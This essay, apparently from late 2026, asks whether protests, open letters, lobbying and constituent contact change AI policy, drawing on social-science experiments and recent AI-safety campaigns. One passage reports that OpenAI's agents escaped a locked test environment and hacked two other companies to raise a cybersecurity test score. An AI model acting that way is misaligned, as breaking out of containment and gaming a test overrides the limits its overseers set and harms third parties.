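Attendance at the 2009 rallies was about half what it would otherwise have been in counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell. Wet and dry counties had voted much alike in 2008 but diverged after the rallies. Dry counties had about 13 percent more local organisers by the following summer, and their rallies in April 2010 were roughly twice as large. An extra 0.1 percent of the population attending the 2009 rallies, or 100 people in a county of 100,000, raised the Republican share of the 2010 vote by 1.9 percentage points. Representatives from dry districts voted more conservatively in Congress, and Democratic incumbents there were more likely to retire.

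As a check, Madestam and his co-authors repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates gave as large a combined effect. The weakest part of the study is its assumption that rain affected politics only by changing how many people came to the rallies. Rain may also make a rally duller and reduce its press coverage. If so, the estimates exaggerate the effect of attendance, though they still show that the rallies mattered.

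Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together strangers, who then formed local groups and recruited their neighbours. They doubt that politicians were treating the crowds as a sign of what voters already thought, because when rain keeps a crowd small, its size isn't evidence of public opinion, and the effect on legislators didn't fade as better information arrived.

The political scientist Omar Wasow found that tactics matter too. He compared how US counties voted for president from 1964 to 1972 with and without a Black-led protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were 90 percent white, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 points, while a violent one lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

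Wasow also used rainfall to study the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that they lowered the Democrats' vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in nearby counties that were mostly white. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, had no clear effect on the vote. When he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon about three times in four.

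Few voters saw any of these protests in person, so Wasow argues that the protests affected them through news coverage. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in late 1962 to 48 percent by the middle of 1963, a year of large nonviolent campaigns. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. There is even less basis for applying these results directly to AI.

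### The 3.5 percent figure

Political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied several hundred campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or end an occupation. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53 percent of the time and violent ones about 26 percent. Chenoweth then noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took an active part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. Later work found exceptions, including the 2011 uprising in Bahrain.

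This finding doesn't carry over directly to the regulation of an industry. A government falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying it, and they are more likely to stop when their own relatives are in the crowd. A legislature doesn't lose power by regulating AI companies, and it may do so without any march. Regulation also comes in degrees, and a later legislature can repeal it, whereas a dictator either falls or stays. Even for revolutions, the figure may not show that participation causes success, because people join a campaign more readily once it looks likely to win.

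Movements can also have an effect with less than 3.5 percent of the population taking part. The Tea Party rallies drew less than 0.3 percent of Americans and still changed votes in Congress. A frontier developer does resemble a government in one respect, though, because it depends on the cooperation of a few thousand skilled people who could refuse.

### Employees who objected

In 2018, Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew, and Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits the employees. But other contractors took over the work, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it to write scripts. The writers had leverage because the studios couldn't easily make films without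 them.

OpenAI's employees had a smaller success in 2026. Greg Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, and planned to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit reports that he backed out amid massive pushback from staff after the Bores primary. The pushback may not have been his only reason, because the network was becoming unpopular elsewhere too. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

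### The fight over the 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Those who demanded that the Senate remove the provision included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators, 17 Republican governors and more than 140 organisations, among them trade unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups. Large technology companies and investors lobbied to keep it.

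Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, after critics told her the exemptions were too weak. Within hours, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

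That margin exaggerates how many senators the campaign persuaded. With the Democrats united, four Republicans were enough to remove the provision. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit. The governors and attorneys general were protecting their own powers, and Blackburn was defending a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. Most of them would probably have objected even if no one had been campaigning about catastrophic risk. But the coalition as a whole clearly changed the result, because the provision had already passed one chamber and had the support of Senate leaders. Its success left California and New York free to pass their frontier AI laws. Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In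 December, Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board controlled the company that developed and sold its models. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of that company. A coalition of several dozen Californian charities, foundations and labour groups asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, to step in. So did a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, who published an open letter called *Not For Private Gain* in April 2025.

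In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and held a stake of about 26 percent. A safety committee of the nonprofit could still halt the release of a model. But the campaigners failed to preserve the old limits on investors' profits, and several groups in the Californian coalition criticised the final agreement.

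The attorneys general might have insisted on much of this anyway, since protecting charitable assets is part of their job and both had begun asking questions before the open letter. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI to stop the conversion. Still, this is one of the stronger pieces of evidence that a small campaign can influence an AI company. The campaign made a specific demand to two officials who could block the plan, and OpenAI changed course within weeks of the letter, naming civic leaders as one of the reasons.

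### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI is a small nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. From late 2024 its staff wrote to members of both houses of the British Parliament, briefed those who replied, and asked them to sign a statement. It called on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, about 7 percent of the two houses, had signed it, including a former defence secretary.

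ControlAI deserves most of the credit for the signatures, because it wrote the statement and arranged the meetings. Some signatories probably held these views already, but few would have had an occasion to declare them without the campaign. The campaign hasn't yet produced a law. Labour had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the briefings, so ControlAI won't be the only explanation if ministers do legislate. Signing also carries very little political risk for a backbencher. The signatures will matter more if the signatories later have to vote on a bill against their party leaders' wishes.

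### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful models. It organises legal protests and lobbies legislators. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and police have arrested its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Neither group has won its main demand.

Few people join AI protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, explained on a podcast that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting. A few activists have tried to make up for the small numbers with more demanding protests. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, after finding a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's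 chief executive, to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. By July 2026 Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to AI researcher Stephanie Chan's comment on the employees' letter. That is close to part of what Trazzi asked for, but so many people were urging the same thing by then that little of the credit can go to the hunger strike.

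PauseAI has done better at getting politicians to endorse a narrow complaint. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by its British branch, that accused Google of breaking a promise about safety reporting when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google denied this.

Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 20 years after the main abolitionist committee formed in 1787, and slavery itself lasted decades more. Transformer points out that that pace would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. Some AI safety researchers also fear that a mass movement would do more harm than good.

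### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

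The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the laboratories wanted a neutral, government-backed body that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Without one, a company that slows down risks losing ground to less careful rivals.

The list grew to 1,324 names within days, according to Willison (2026). On the day of publication, a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy with 1,134 names, of which 267 were anonymous. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, signed too. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that compares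 signatures on the first day with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 96 percent of the staff at these companies hadn't signed, though senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee. Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was missing.

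Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic did so outright and pointed to research it had published in June that had already called for such tools. OpenAI was more cautious, accepting that the world might one day need to pace AI development and saying it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The letter's wording was mild enough for people with very different views to sign, and The Decoder points out that they disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague signed but added that he was not in favour of stopping. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter played down the danger, for instance by opening with AI's benefits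 and suggesting that better security could contain a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi agrees that the letter is vague but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories.

The organisers of the employees' letter gained by asking for less, as a larger letter shows. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. About 40 times as many people signed it as signed the employees' letter, but no frontier developer adopted the demand. The employees had asked for something their companies could endorse without changing their plans.

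### Was it the letter or the break-ins?

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause was the most concrete slowdown of the summer.

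The US government had also begun to intervene before the employees wrote to it. According to Nolan, in the two months before the letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

The letter is a more plausible cause of what company leaders said in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, had signed the letter partly because it would establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. An executive who knows that rivals' senior scientists favour coordination takes less risk in calling for it.

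But Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the September consensus followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI threatens humanity. Musk also called for a slowdown, although his company had been missing from the letter, so a company's leader can evidently support one without a large group of signatories on the staff.

By December, Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei denied any safety incident had caused the delay. OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Amodei also called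 for a federal law that would require outside testing and let a regulator ban dangerous models.

The delay fits the spirit of the letter, but Amodei had signed the letter himself, and his company had called for pacing tools a month before the letter appeared. The same beliefs could explain both his signature and the delay. He also had commercial reasons to look responsible, since Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November.

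The government's response has been narrower than the employees' request. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. They also promised controls to stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", which sounds much more like a response to the break-ins than to the letter. Outside auditors could one day help verify a slowdown, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

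Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, became noticeably more optimistic about humanity's choices when the letter came out. thezvi notes that such a change of mind reflects both the letter's effect on the world and the discovery that so many people would sign it. If the support already existed, much of the good news predated the letter.

The break-ins compete with the letter for credit, but they may also have helped it. In 2025, the research group Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence that shocking events rarely create a movement but do amplify an existing movement's message. On this view, the break-ins made people listen, and the letter gave them a specific request to consider. That seems the best explanation of that summer's events, although they came too close together for anyone to measure their effects separately. The break-ins probably did more to change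 what companies did, while the letter probably did more to change what their leaders could say.

### Local opposition to data centres

The largest popular effort connected with AI has mostly opposed new data centres. Residents across the United States have campaigned against them because they worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that a moratorium on new data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats in the House. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and voters elected dozens of Democrats who had campaigned against technology companies, according to NDTV Profit.

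Residents campaigned for the restrictions and then voted for them, so it is easy to credit those residents with the result. The candidates' success is harder to explain, because the same voters were angry about the cost of living and many would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

These victories do less to reduce catastrophic risk than they appear to. A company that can't build in one city can usually build in another, perhaps at a higher price or after some delay. If enough places refused, developers would have less computing power and might train new models more slowly, but planning rules don't require them to test models or report accidents. Local campaigners can also be satisfied with cheaper electricity or a quieter cooling system, and then stop.

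The two causes therefore overlap only partly. PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that the two sides can't even agree on how much water data centres use. Even so, the local campaigns have given politicians a reason to talk about AI, which years of expert warnings had largely failed to do.

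### How many voters care

In the NBC exit poll from November 2026, two-thirds of American voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 72 percent of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62 percent in 2023.

Far fewer people probably vote on AI than say it matters to them. AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of those in the exit poll, but some may have voted the same way regardless. Someone who is anxious about AI and has always voted Democratic can truthfully say that the issue mattered to her and still vote as usual. Neither the exit poll nor the earlier survey that ranked 39 issues measures how many people changed their vote because of AI. The number who did so over catastrophic risk in particular is also unknown, but almost certainly smaller.

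Politicians may respond before anyone has measured it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters on AI than of the industry's money. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, has called for federal guardrails on AI even though he was one of the candidates who gained most from Leading the Future's spending.

Advocates still have to turn public worry into legislation, and passing a bill is harder than blocking one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won at least 56 seats, so they may need four Republican votes, the same number it took to defeat the moratorium in 2025. This time they would also need the president's signature.

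## What does one more person add to a collective effort?

The campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have won without most of the organisations that joined it. Its success is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to join the next campaign. They need to know the marginal effect, the change that one more participant makes. Dividing a victory by the number of participants gives only the average effect.

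The average effect per participant can differ greatly from what one more person adds. In a Michigan experiment on phoning legislators, 22 calls seemed to work as well as 65. If so, the last 43 callers added nothing, although all 65 took part in a campaign that worked. In other cases the average understates one person's effect, because an early participant brings in dozens of others.

### Why small groups organise more easily

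The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign wins cleaner air or a favourable law, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested member will therefore pay for the whole campaign only if:

member's share of the benefit × total benefit to the group > cost of the campaign

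Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and would win a rule worth $10 million to the group. If the group is five equal companies, each gains $2 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the full cost alone. If the group is a million citizens, each gains $10, and nobody would pay $1 million for that. They would all gain if each gave $1, but each would gain more by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay.

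A second advantage of small groups is that members notice when somebody isn't helping. Olson argued that large groups usually have to compel people to contribute, as some trade unions do with dues, or offer members-only benefits, such as cheap insurance. A large organisation can also divide into small local groups, where people notice when a member is absent.

Olson's account helps explain why a few rich donors could set up Leading the Future quickly, while the much larger number of people who want AI regulated have been slower to organise. It explains less about people who campaign for the sake of others. They count the benefit to everyone, so the personal share in Olson's formula doesn't limit them. They may still hold back because they expect others to do the work, and if they are right, their time may be better spent elsewhere.

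### Early joiners and late ones

People also watch each other before they act. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others they must see join before they will join too. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

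If someone whose threshold is 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, one person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

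In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, that is, when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

The example also shows that early joiners have far more influence than late ones, although nobody could tell them apart by looking at the crowd. If the person with threshold *k* stays home, the *k* people with lower thresholds still join, but nobody with a higher one does. The riot therefore loses 100 − *k* people, which is 99 if *k* is 1, 50 if *k* is 50, and only the absentee if *k* is 99.

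This extreme dependence arises because exactly one person has each threshold. With two people at each, any one of the 200 could stay at home and the other 199 would still riot. The outcome also became less sensitive to small changes in who was present when Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour, probably because somebody sometimes joins before their threshold is reached and fills the gap left by a missing person.

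An early joiner in a movement on AI therefore adds most when others are waiting for one more person, can see that person join, and have nobody else to follow. If the next most willing colleague wants to see 20 names on a letter before she signs, a second signature won't persuade her. Anonymous signers of the AI employees' letter added to the total, but a hesitant colleague couldn't tell from the list whether any of them were on her team.

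A late joiner mostly adds one to the count, which matters if the count is near a level that would sway a legislator. Going first is also less risky for some people than for others. Granovetter expected teachers with tenure to be more willing to strike than those without it. Similarly, a senior researcher with savings risks less by signing early than a new employee on a work visa does.

### What happened when constituents contacted legislators

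Researchers can test a legislator's response more easily than a movement's growth, because they can choose at random which legislators hear from the public. Daniel Bergan, a public policy researcher at Michigan State University, did this with an email campaign in New Hampshire, in a study published in 2009. Volunteers wrote to randomly chosen state legislators in favour of a bill, and Bergan compared their votes with those of the other legislators. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence, each targeted legislator received about three emails, and the campaign raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan calls the effect "substantial" and suggests that phone calls might do even better, in a conclusion reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009).

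Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls in Michigan. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that legislators whom constituents had called were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the number of calls mattered, but if anything, 65 calls were slightly less effective.

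A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail about most bills, so even three emails could change a vote. The true effect is still probably smaller than 20 points, because votes would swing sharply with every campaign if a handful of emails usually moved a fifth of a legislature. The two experiments also covered only one bill each.

### Why lobbyists had no effect in four other experiments

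*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In each, the lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about a bill or budget item, and the researchers checked whether those legislators were more likely to support it publicly.

| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Sign of support | Support without the information | Support with it |
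|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, briefings in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, two emails | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | President of a trade association, email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

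None of the differences was statistically significant. The citizen advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, and he met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, so his failure wasn't due to a lack of access. In the same experiment, a legislative staffer gave other members the same information, and their support was 26.7 percent. Part of that gap arose because the staffer happened to be assigned more popular bills. Adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at about 4 percentage points.

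These results don't contradict Bergan's, because Camp and his colleagues tested whether facts from a lobbyist persuade legislators, while Bergan tested whether hearing from voters does. In two of the northern experiments, the lobbyist also asked the comparison group to tweet and left out only the research report. A legislator has to vote on a bill that reaches the floor but can easily ignore a request to tweet. The first northern experiment produced only nine tweets, six of them from legislators who hadn't received the report, and such small numbers could hide a modest effect.

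Who sends the message probably matters most. Camp and his colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2020) in which a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying, explains why legislators might discount what lobbyists tell them. Civil engineers, for example, always gain from spending on bridges, so a legislator can't tell from their advice whether the bridges are in bad shape. A staffer with no client is easier to believe, and a constituent is a good source on what at least one voter in the district wants.

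Legislators seem to want that information. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. According to the study's abstract, which Washington Monthly reprinted, those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Members of Congress may learn from their mail in a similar way. The Monkey Cage's *How constituent contact matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013) describes interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff and reports that letters, emails and calls shaped their picture of the district.

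### Signing, writing and volunteering

Signing a letter takes the least commitment, and unless the signer is well known, almost anyone else's signature would do as well. An ordinary signature helps by raising the count and showing others that it is safe to sign. Prominent names helped both ControlAI's statement in Britain and the employees' letter attract attention, but nobody has measured how much an ordinary signature added to either.

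A constituent who calls or writes is harder to replace, because only people in the district can do it. This role also has the best experimental evidence. *Writing Your Representatives* used the two Bergan experiments to estimate how many messages it takes, in expectation, to change the result of a vote:

chance per message = change in votes per message × number of legislators × chance that a small shift in votes changes the result

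Changing one vote takes an estimated 17,000 messages in a state legislature the size of Michigan's, with a plausible range from 6,200 to 130,000, and about 2.2 million in Congress. At the review's value for volunteers' time, each message costs about $26, so changing one vote costs about $440,000 in the state legislature and about $58 million in Congress.

The figure for Congress is the weaker of the two, because the review scaled it up from the state results by population and then doubled it. The calculation also assumes every message counts equally, though the Michigan calls give some reason to doubt this. One of a few letters about an obscure state bill may well matter more than one of hundreds about a famous bill. In the review's survey evidence, congressional staff said they gave more weight to individual messages than to form letters, but they have an obvious reason to say they listen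 to voters.

Regular volunteers add to a campaign mainly by getting other people to act. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Porter Magee, 2020) summarises two studies of this by the political scientist Hahrie Han. In the first, canvassers stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental group. When canvassers recited facts about water pollution, 49 percent donated, but when they also described growing up near a lake that was now endangered, 68 percent did.

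In the second study, a healthcare group phoned its members to invite them to an event. Of those who heard a standard message, 1.4 percent came, compared with 11 percent of those whose caller mentioned their past involvement and asked for their advice. At those rates, 100 personal calls bring about ten more people than 100 standard ones. Volunteers also rarely displace anyone, because a campaign that gains a reliable volunteer usually keeps the ones it had, whereas hiring one applicant for a paid post means turning away another.

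### Giving money

A donor pays for work that somebody else does, and another donor's money could pay for it just as well. If a foundation has decided to top up a group's budget to $500,000, Ben's gift of $1,000 saves the foundation $1,000. He adds more by giving to a group that large funders have overlooked or to a candidate in a small race.

Giving to politicians can also buy access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices on behalf of local members who had donated to campaigns, and found that contributions made access easier. But getting a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote. *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015) found that contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while constituents' contacts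 seemed to have a substantial one. Jeff Smith had seen both kinds of pressure as a Missouri state senator, but he didn't assign them at random.

People asked for money seem to wonder how much difference they would make. Porter Magee describes an experiment in which a healthcare group wrote to 11,895 potential supporters. Telling them about its plans increased donations, but telling them about its past successes didn't. In a follow-up survey, the researchers found that past success made people question what their own contribution would add.

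### How many professional advocates are there?

Professional advocates get to know decision-makers, negotiate over bills and hold coalitions together. The best public count of them in the United States, made in 2025 from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, found the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates on AI governance and about 200 researchers, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The person who made the count wanted funders to move money from research to advocacy. He led a ten-person advocacy group that most of the field's large donors had refused to fund, and he left its staff out of the figures.

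In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens identified 77 organisations working on AI safety research, policy and communication, and also concluded that policy advocacy is neglected. 80,000 Hours recommends seven advocacy organisations in the United States and says that several others are growing or starting up. There are therefore probably more than 56 advocates now. When there were 56, one more increased the field by nearly 2 percent.

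80,000 Hours also cites a survey of AI safety leaders that identified advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. This appears to be *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports answers from 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk in February 2026. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas as most needing significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

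These people know the field well, but they aren't neutral. The organisers invited leaders of work on existential risk, so nearly all the guests already thought the danger was serious, and some may run groups that would receive the extra money. A critic complained that most guests came from one like-minded circle and had received a reading list beforehand. The organisers partly accepted the first point and replied to the second that many guests had probably answered before reading much. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also uses the survey to argue for more funding for advocacy, and its author discloses that he runs a think tank that does such work.

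Even if more people should work in advocacy, someone who takes a job there adds only the difference between their work and the next-best applicant's, plus whatever that applicant does instead. Suppose Ana would be 20 percent more effective than the runner-up. If the runner-up leaves the field, Ana's taking the job adds a fifth of the work the runner-up would have done in it. If the runner-up finds an equally useful job elsewhere, it adds 1.2 times that work. 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, which suggests that the gap between first and second choice can be large.

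Well-connected lobbyists changed nothing in the experiments by Camp and his colleagues, which is discouraging for this role. But they contacted legislators once or twice about proposals that were largely settled. Camp and his colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more at an earlier stage, when legislators are drafting a bill or deciding what to take up. The groups that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 in California worked at that stage. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, a study of letters and lobbying on climate bills in California, also suggests that groups with little money can shift policy even when others are lobbying.

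### Employees, organisers and founders

An employee of a frontier developer can refuse to do something the company needs. 80,000 Hours argues that such employees have remarkable leverage because their talent is so rare. More than 3,000 people signed the 2018 letter against Google's drone work, so no single signature was decisive. The few people who understand a particular training system are harder to replace than a petition's signatories, and one of them may have more influence by objecting in a meeting than by signing. If she resigns, she gains a public voice but loses that influence, and her successor may care less about safety. The evidence is a few famous cases, and failed internal objections rarely become public.

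Organisers decide whom to ask and what to say, so their effect depends on how many people respond. When Han's healthcare group emailed its members to ask them to sign a pledge, 3.7 percent signed after a standard message. When the email repeated something the member had once told the group, 11 percent signed. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 members, an organiser who sent the second kind of email would collect 110 signatures instead of 37.

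An organiser can also choose a message that backfires. In a climate experiment with 101,451 people, which Porter Magee also describes, messages about threats to people's health and food made participants more worried about the environment but reduced petition signatures by 13 to 15 percent. The researchers thought the messages frightened people into guarding their own time and money. Campaigns that warn of catastrophe could have the same problem.

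Good organisers are hard to replace, partly because they know their members. Their skill also increases what people in other roles contribute, since most people who call a legislator do so because somebody asked them. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports on the effect of such requests during the argument over Brexit. A British campaign assigned 119,362 supporters to a test of whether mass emails would get them to write to their members of Parliament, and the emails affected how many people wrote.

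A founder creates jobs for other people. How much this adds depends on whether somebody else would soon have started a similar group. The new group may also hire people who would have done equally good work elsewhere, in which case it adds less than its achievements suggest. One respondent to the survey of AI safety leaders thought attracting experienced people who could start and lead competent organisations was much more important than recruiting junior people.

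Researchers can't randomly assign people to found organisations, so the evidence comes from examples. ControlAI is an encouraging one, but groups that closed after a year are much harder to find, and a would-be founder who looks only at groups that survived will be too optimistic.

### Can ordinary people do anything?

Many people who worry about AI feel they can only watch while a few executives and politicians decide everything. One reasonable argument for this view is that in fields such as scientific research, the best contributors achieve far more than the average one, and AI safety may be similar. Most people will never run a laboratory, and few have the skills to do original research on controlling AI.

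The usual reply is that this compares people with each other and doesn't show how much an average person achieves. Someone who does a thousandth as much as the most influential campaigner might still do a lot of good if the problem is important and few people are working on it. That is correct, but it shows only that an ordinary contribution could be large. A second reply is that many small contributions add up to a large one, but the total could be large even if the next contribution adds nothing.

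Ordinary people have some advantages over prominent ones. The chief executive of an AI lab can't write to a state senator as a constituent unless he lives in her district, and a well-funded lobbyist may be less persuasive than a pharmacist with no financial interest in the bill. Writing to a state legislator who has received two letters on an AI bill takes an evening, and could achieve more than posting another comment on a forum where everyone already worries about AI, which probably achieves very little.

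## Could either route make things worse?

Ana's calculation included a 1 in 1,000 chance that her law would do harm, which reduced her expected benefit by two-fifths. A campaign can also do harm before any law passes. A candidate may provoke opponents who had ignored the subject, and a protest movement may attract someone willing to use violence. 80,000 Hours encourages its readers to consider running, but warns that the effect of winning an election "could be negative".

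### The 2022 argument against seeking power directly

Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress drew much of its support from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good. After he lost, most effective altruists who wrote about the race asked how to win the next one, but one critic argued that the movement shouldn't try.

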